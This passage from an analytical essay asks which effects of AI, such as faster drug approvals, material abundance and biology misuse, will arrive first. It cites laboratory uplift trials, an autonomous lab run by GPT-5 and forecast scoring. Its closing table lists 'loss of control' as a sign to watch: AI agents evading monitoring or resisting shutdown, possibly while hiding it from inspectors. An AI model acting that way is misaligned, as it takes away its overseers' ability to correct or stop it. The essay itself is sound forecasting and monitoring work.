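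Similar numbers can also measure different things. IQVIA's 17 months covers all the gaps in a programme, while Clinical Trials Arena describes an analysis by Tufts University's drug development centre in which 82 percent of programmes had a gap of about 17 months between phases 2 and 3 alone. In Applied Clinical Trials' *Characterizing White Space in the Quest to Drive Development Speed*, the head of the Tufts group says companies had measured such gaps for years without publishing the results.

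Even a proven way to run trials faster would take time to spread. In a survey with 631 responses, Tufts CSDD found that drug developers take 5.8 years on average to adopt a new method for running trials, and the contract firms that run trials for them take about half as long. An AI tool that halved enrolment time could therefore exist for years before average trial times fell much.

Davidson and Hadshar use a construction time of one to two years for factories. The US Census Bureau publishes average construction times for private non-residential buildings, but these don't include the time between finishing a building and having a working factory. Willow Run was producing bombers about a year and a half after construction began, but took about three years to reach its planned rate. A useful measurement would run from the start of construction until the factory reached 90 percent of its planned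 output.

### Experiments in laboratories

A randomised trial can show whether AI itself speeds up a step. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that model the work of making a virus. About half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use the leading language models of mid-2025. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

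So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. With groups of this size, it would have had an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the success rate with AI had reached roughly 22 percent. When the researchers combined the results of all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Both groups still named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

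The models had done far better on written questions and computer tasks than in the laboratory trial. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025 an OpenAI model outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) contrasts the laboratory trial with a study of computer-based biology tasks, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. So digital effects came before physical ones even within a single field.

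The AI's mistakes held participants back, as did their own clumsiness. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went through the participants' conversations with the AI and found that it often gave them wrong advice, including on a step that needed only a computer. Models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger effect. At least one AI company, Reflection, has begun laboratory trials of more capable models, which *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes as at an early stage.

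The novice trial is better evidence about misuse than about medicine, because experienced scientists rather than novices develop drugs. To compare medicine with abundance, researchers could give the same AI to half of a group of drug laboratories and half of a group of factory construction teams, and measure how much time it saved in each group. If the laboratories with the AI finished 40 percent sooner and the construction teams with it 10 percent sooner, that would be evidence that medicine would come first, at least until robots replaced the construction teams.

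Tests of automated laboratories can show how much waiting biology requires. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected OpenAI's GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory and had it look for a cheaper way to make a test protein. After six rounds of experiments in six months, the cost was $422 a gram, 40 percent below the previous record of $698. Each reaction took about 20 hours, so six in a row would take five days, or 3 percent of the six months. More robots or better planning could in principle have saved much of the rest. This supports the view that AI will find ways around bottlenecks, but researchers would still need far more than five days to see whether a treatment makes mice live longer.

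*A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that people chose the problem and set the limits of the search. The biggest improvement came when GPT-5 gained access to the internet and to a paper by the previous record holders, but the staff improved some of the ingredients at the same time. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5, because no team of human scientists was given the same robots for comparison.

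Claims from automated laboratories also need checking. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a January 2026 correction revised earlier claims about how many new materials the robotic laboratory A-Lab had made.

### Forecasts that someone can score

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results of the novice trial before anyone knew them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 12 percent of novices would succeed without AI and 27 percent with it, more than double the rate. Virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off, predicting 30 and 40 percent. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest, with 8 and 16 percent.

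After seeing the results, the forecasters predicted that 7 percent of people with AI would succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. A repeat would show whether the forecasters had overcorrected.

One could score forecasts of which effect comes first. A forecaster gives the probability p that one effect will come before another, and scores (1 − p)² if it does and p² if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who says 70 percent scores 0.09 if right and 0.49 if wrong, while someone who says 50 percent scores 0.25 either way.

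Within a few years, we could know whether regulators will approve a drug discovered by AI before companies ship a million humanoid robots in one year. If shipments keep quadrupling from about 50,000 in 2026, they will pass a million in 2029, a little before rentosertib's likely approval. But if zasocitinib counts as discovered by AI, the drug approval could come first, in early 2027. Forecasters would have to agree on whether it counts before they made their predictions.

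One correct answer about the order could be luck. Someone who guessed the order of 20 unrelated pairs by tossing a coin would get at least 14 right about 6 percent of the time. Pairs that depend on the same event, such as a sudden jump in AI ability, provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated pairs. Someone who predicts the order correctly for ordinary products might also get it wrong for a fast takeoff.

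### Early signs

A useful early sign appears before the effect itself and is more likely under one order than under another. Suppose someone thinks life extension and abundance are equally likely to come first, and that a regulator is three times as likely to accept a measure of ageing in futures where life extension comes first. If a regulator then accepts one, this person should raise their probability that life extension comes first from 50 to 75 percent. Rising investment in AI should change their estimate much less, because they would expect it in both cases.

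Some evidence is easy to misread. Our World in Data's *Average clinical trial study length, by phase* (2025) includes only completed trials, so grouping them by starting year makes recent trials look short because the long ones are still running. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a test of 100 routine laboratory tasks. The test measures how well AI interprets results, so scores could rise sharply before any experiment ran faster.

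The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, publishes yearly counts of industrial robots in use. The International Energy Agency publishes figures on electricity, which new factories would need in large amounts. In the table, evidence against an effect counts only against its early arrival, and the numerical thresholds are suggestions.

| Effect | Early sign | Evidence against | Where to find the data |
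|---|---|---|---|
| New medicines | The median time from phase 1 to approval falls below eight years | It stays near ten years while AI-designed drugs fill the trials | IQVIA Institute; Our World in Data |
| Life extension | A regulator accepts a measure of ageing as a surrogate endpoint | Drugs improve the measure, but patients die at the same rate | The FDA's list of surrogate endpoints; trial registries |
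| Material abundance | The number of working robots doubles in under two years, and electricity generation grows by more than 10 percent a year | Robot numbers soar, but factories produce little more | International Federation of Robotics; International Energy Agency |
| Job loss | Experienced workers in exposed jobs lose work, as well as beginners | Employment in those jobs keeps pace with other jobs | Official employment statistics; studies of payroll records |
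| Cyberattacks | Criminals use AI agents to break into many organisations | Losses stay flat as AI gets better at hacking | The FBI's yearly report on internet crime; AI developers' incident reports |
| Misuse of biology | Novices with AI succeed at laboratory tasks far more often than novices without it | Large trials with newer models find no difference | Published trials; AI developers' safety reports |
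| Better forecasting and advice | AI beats the best human forecasters on questions about the future | AI does well on tests, but officials ignore its forecasts | Metaculus; Forecasting Research Institute |
| Shifts of power | Governments collect a falling share of revenue from wages, and armies replace soldiers with machines | Governments still depend on workers and soldiers after AI does most office work | National budgets; military personnel figures |
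| Loss of control | AI agents evade monitoring or resist shutdown in ordinary use | Independent inspectors find no such behaviour, though a capable AI might hide it | AI developers' incident reports; METR |
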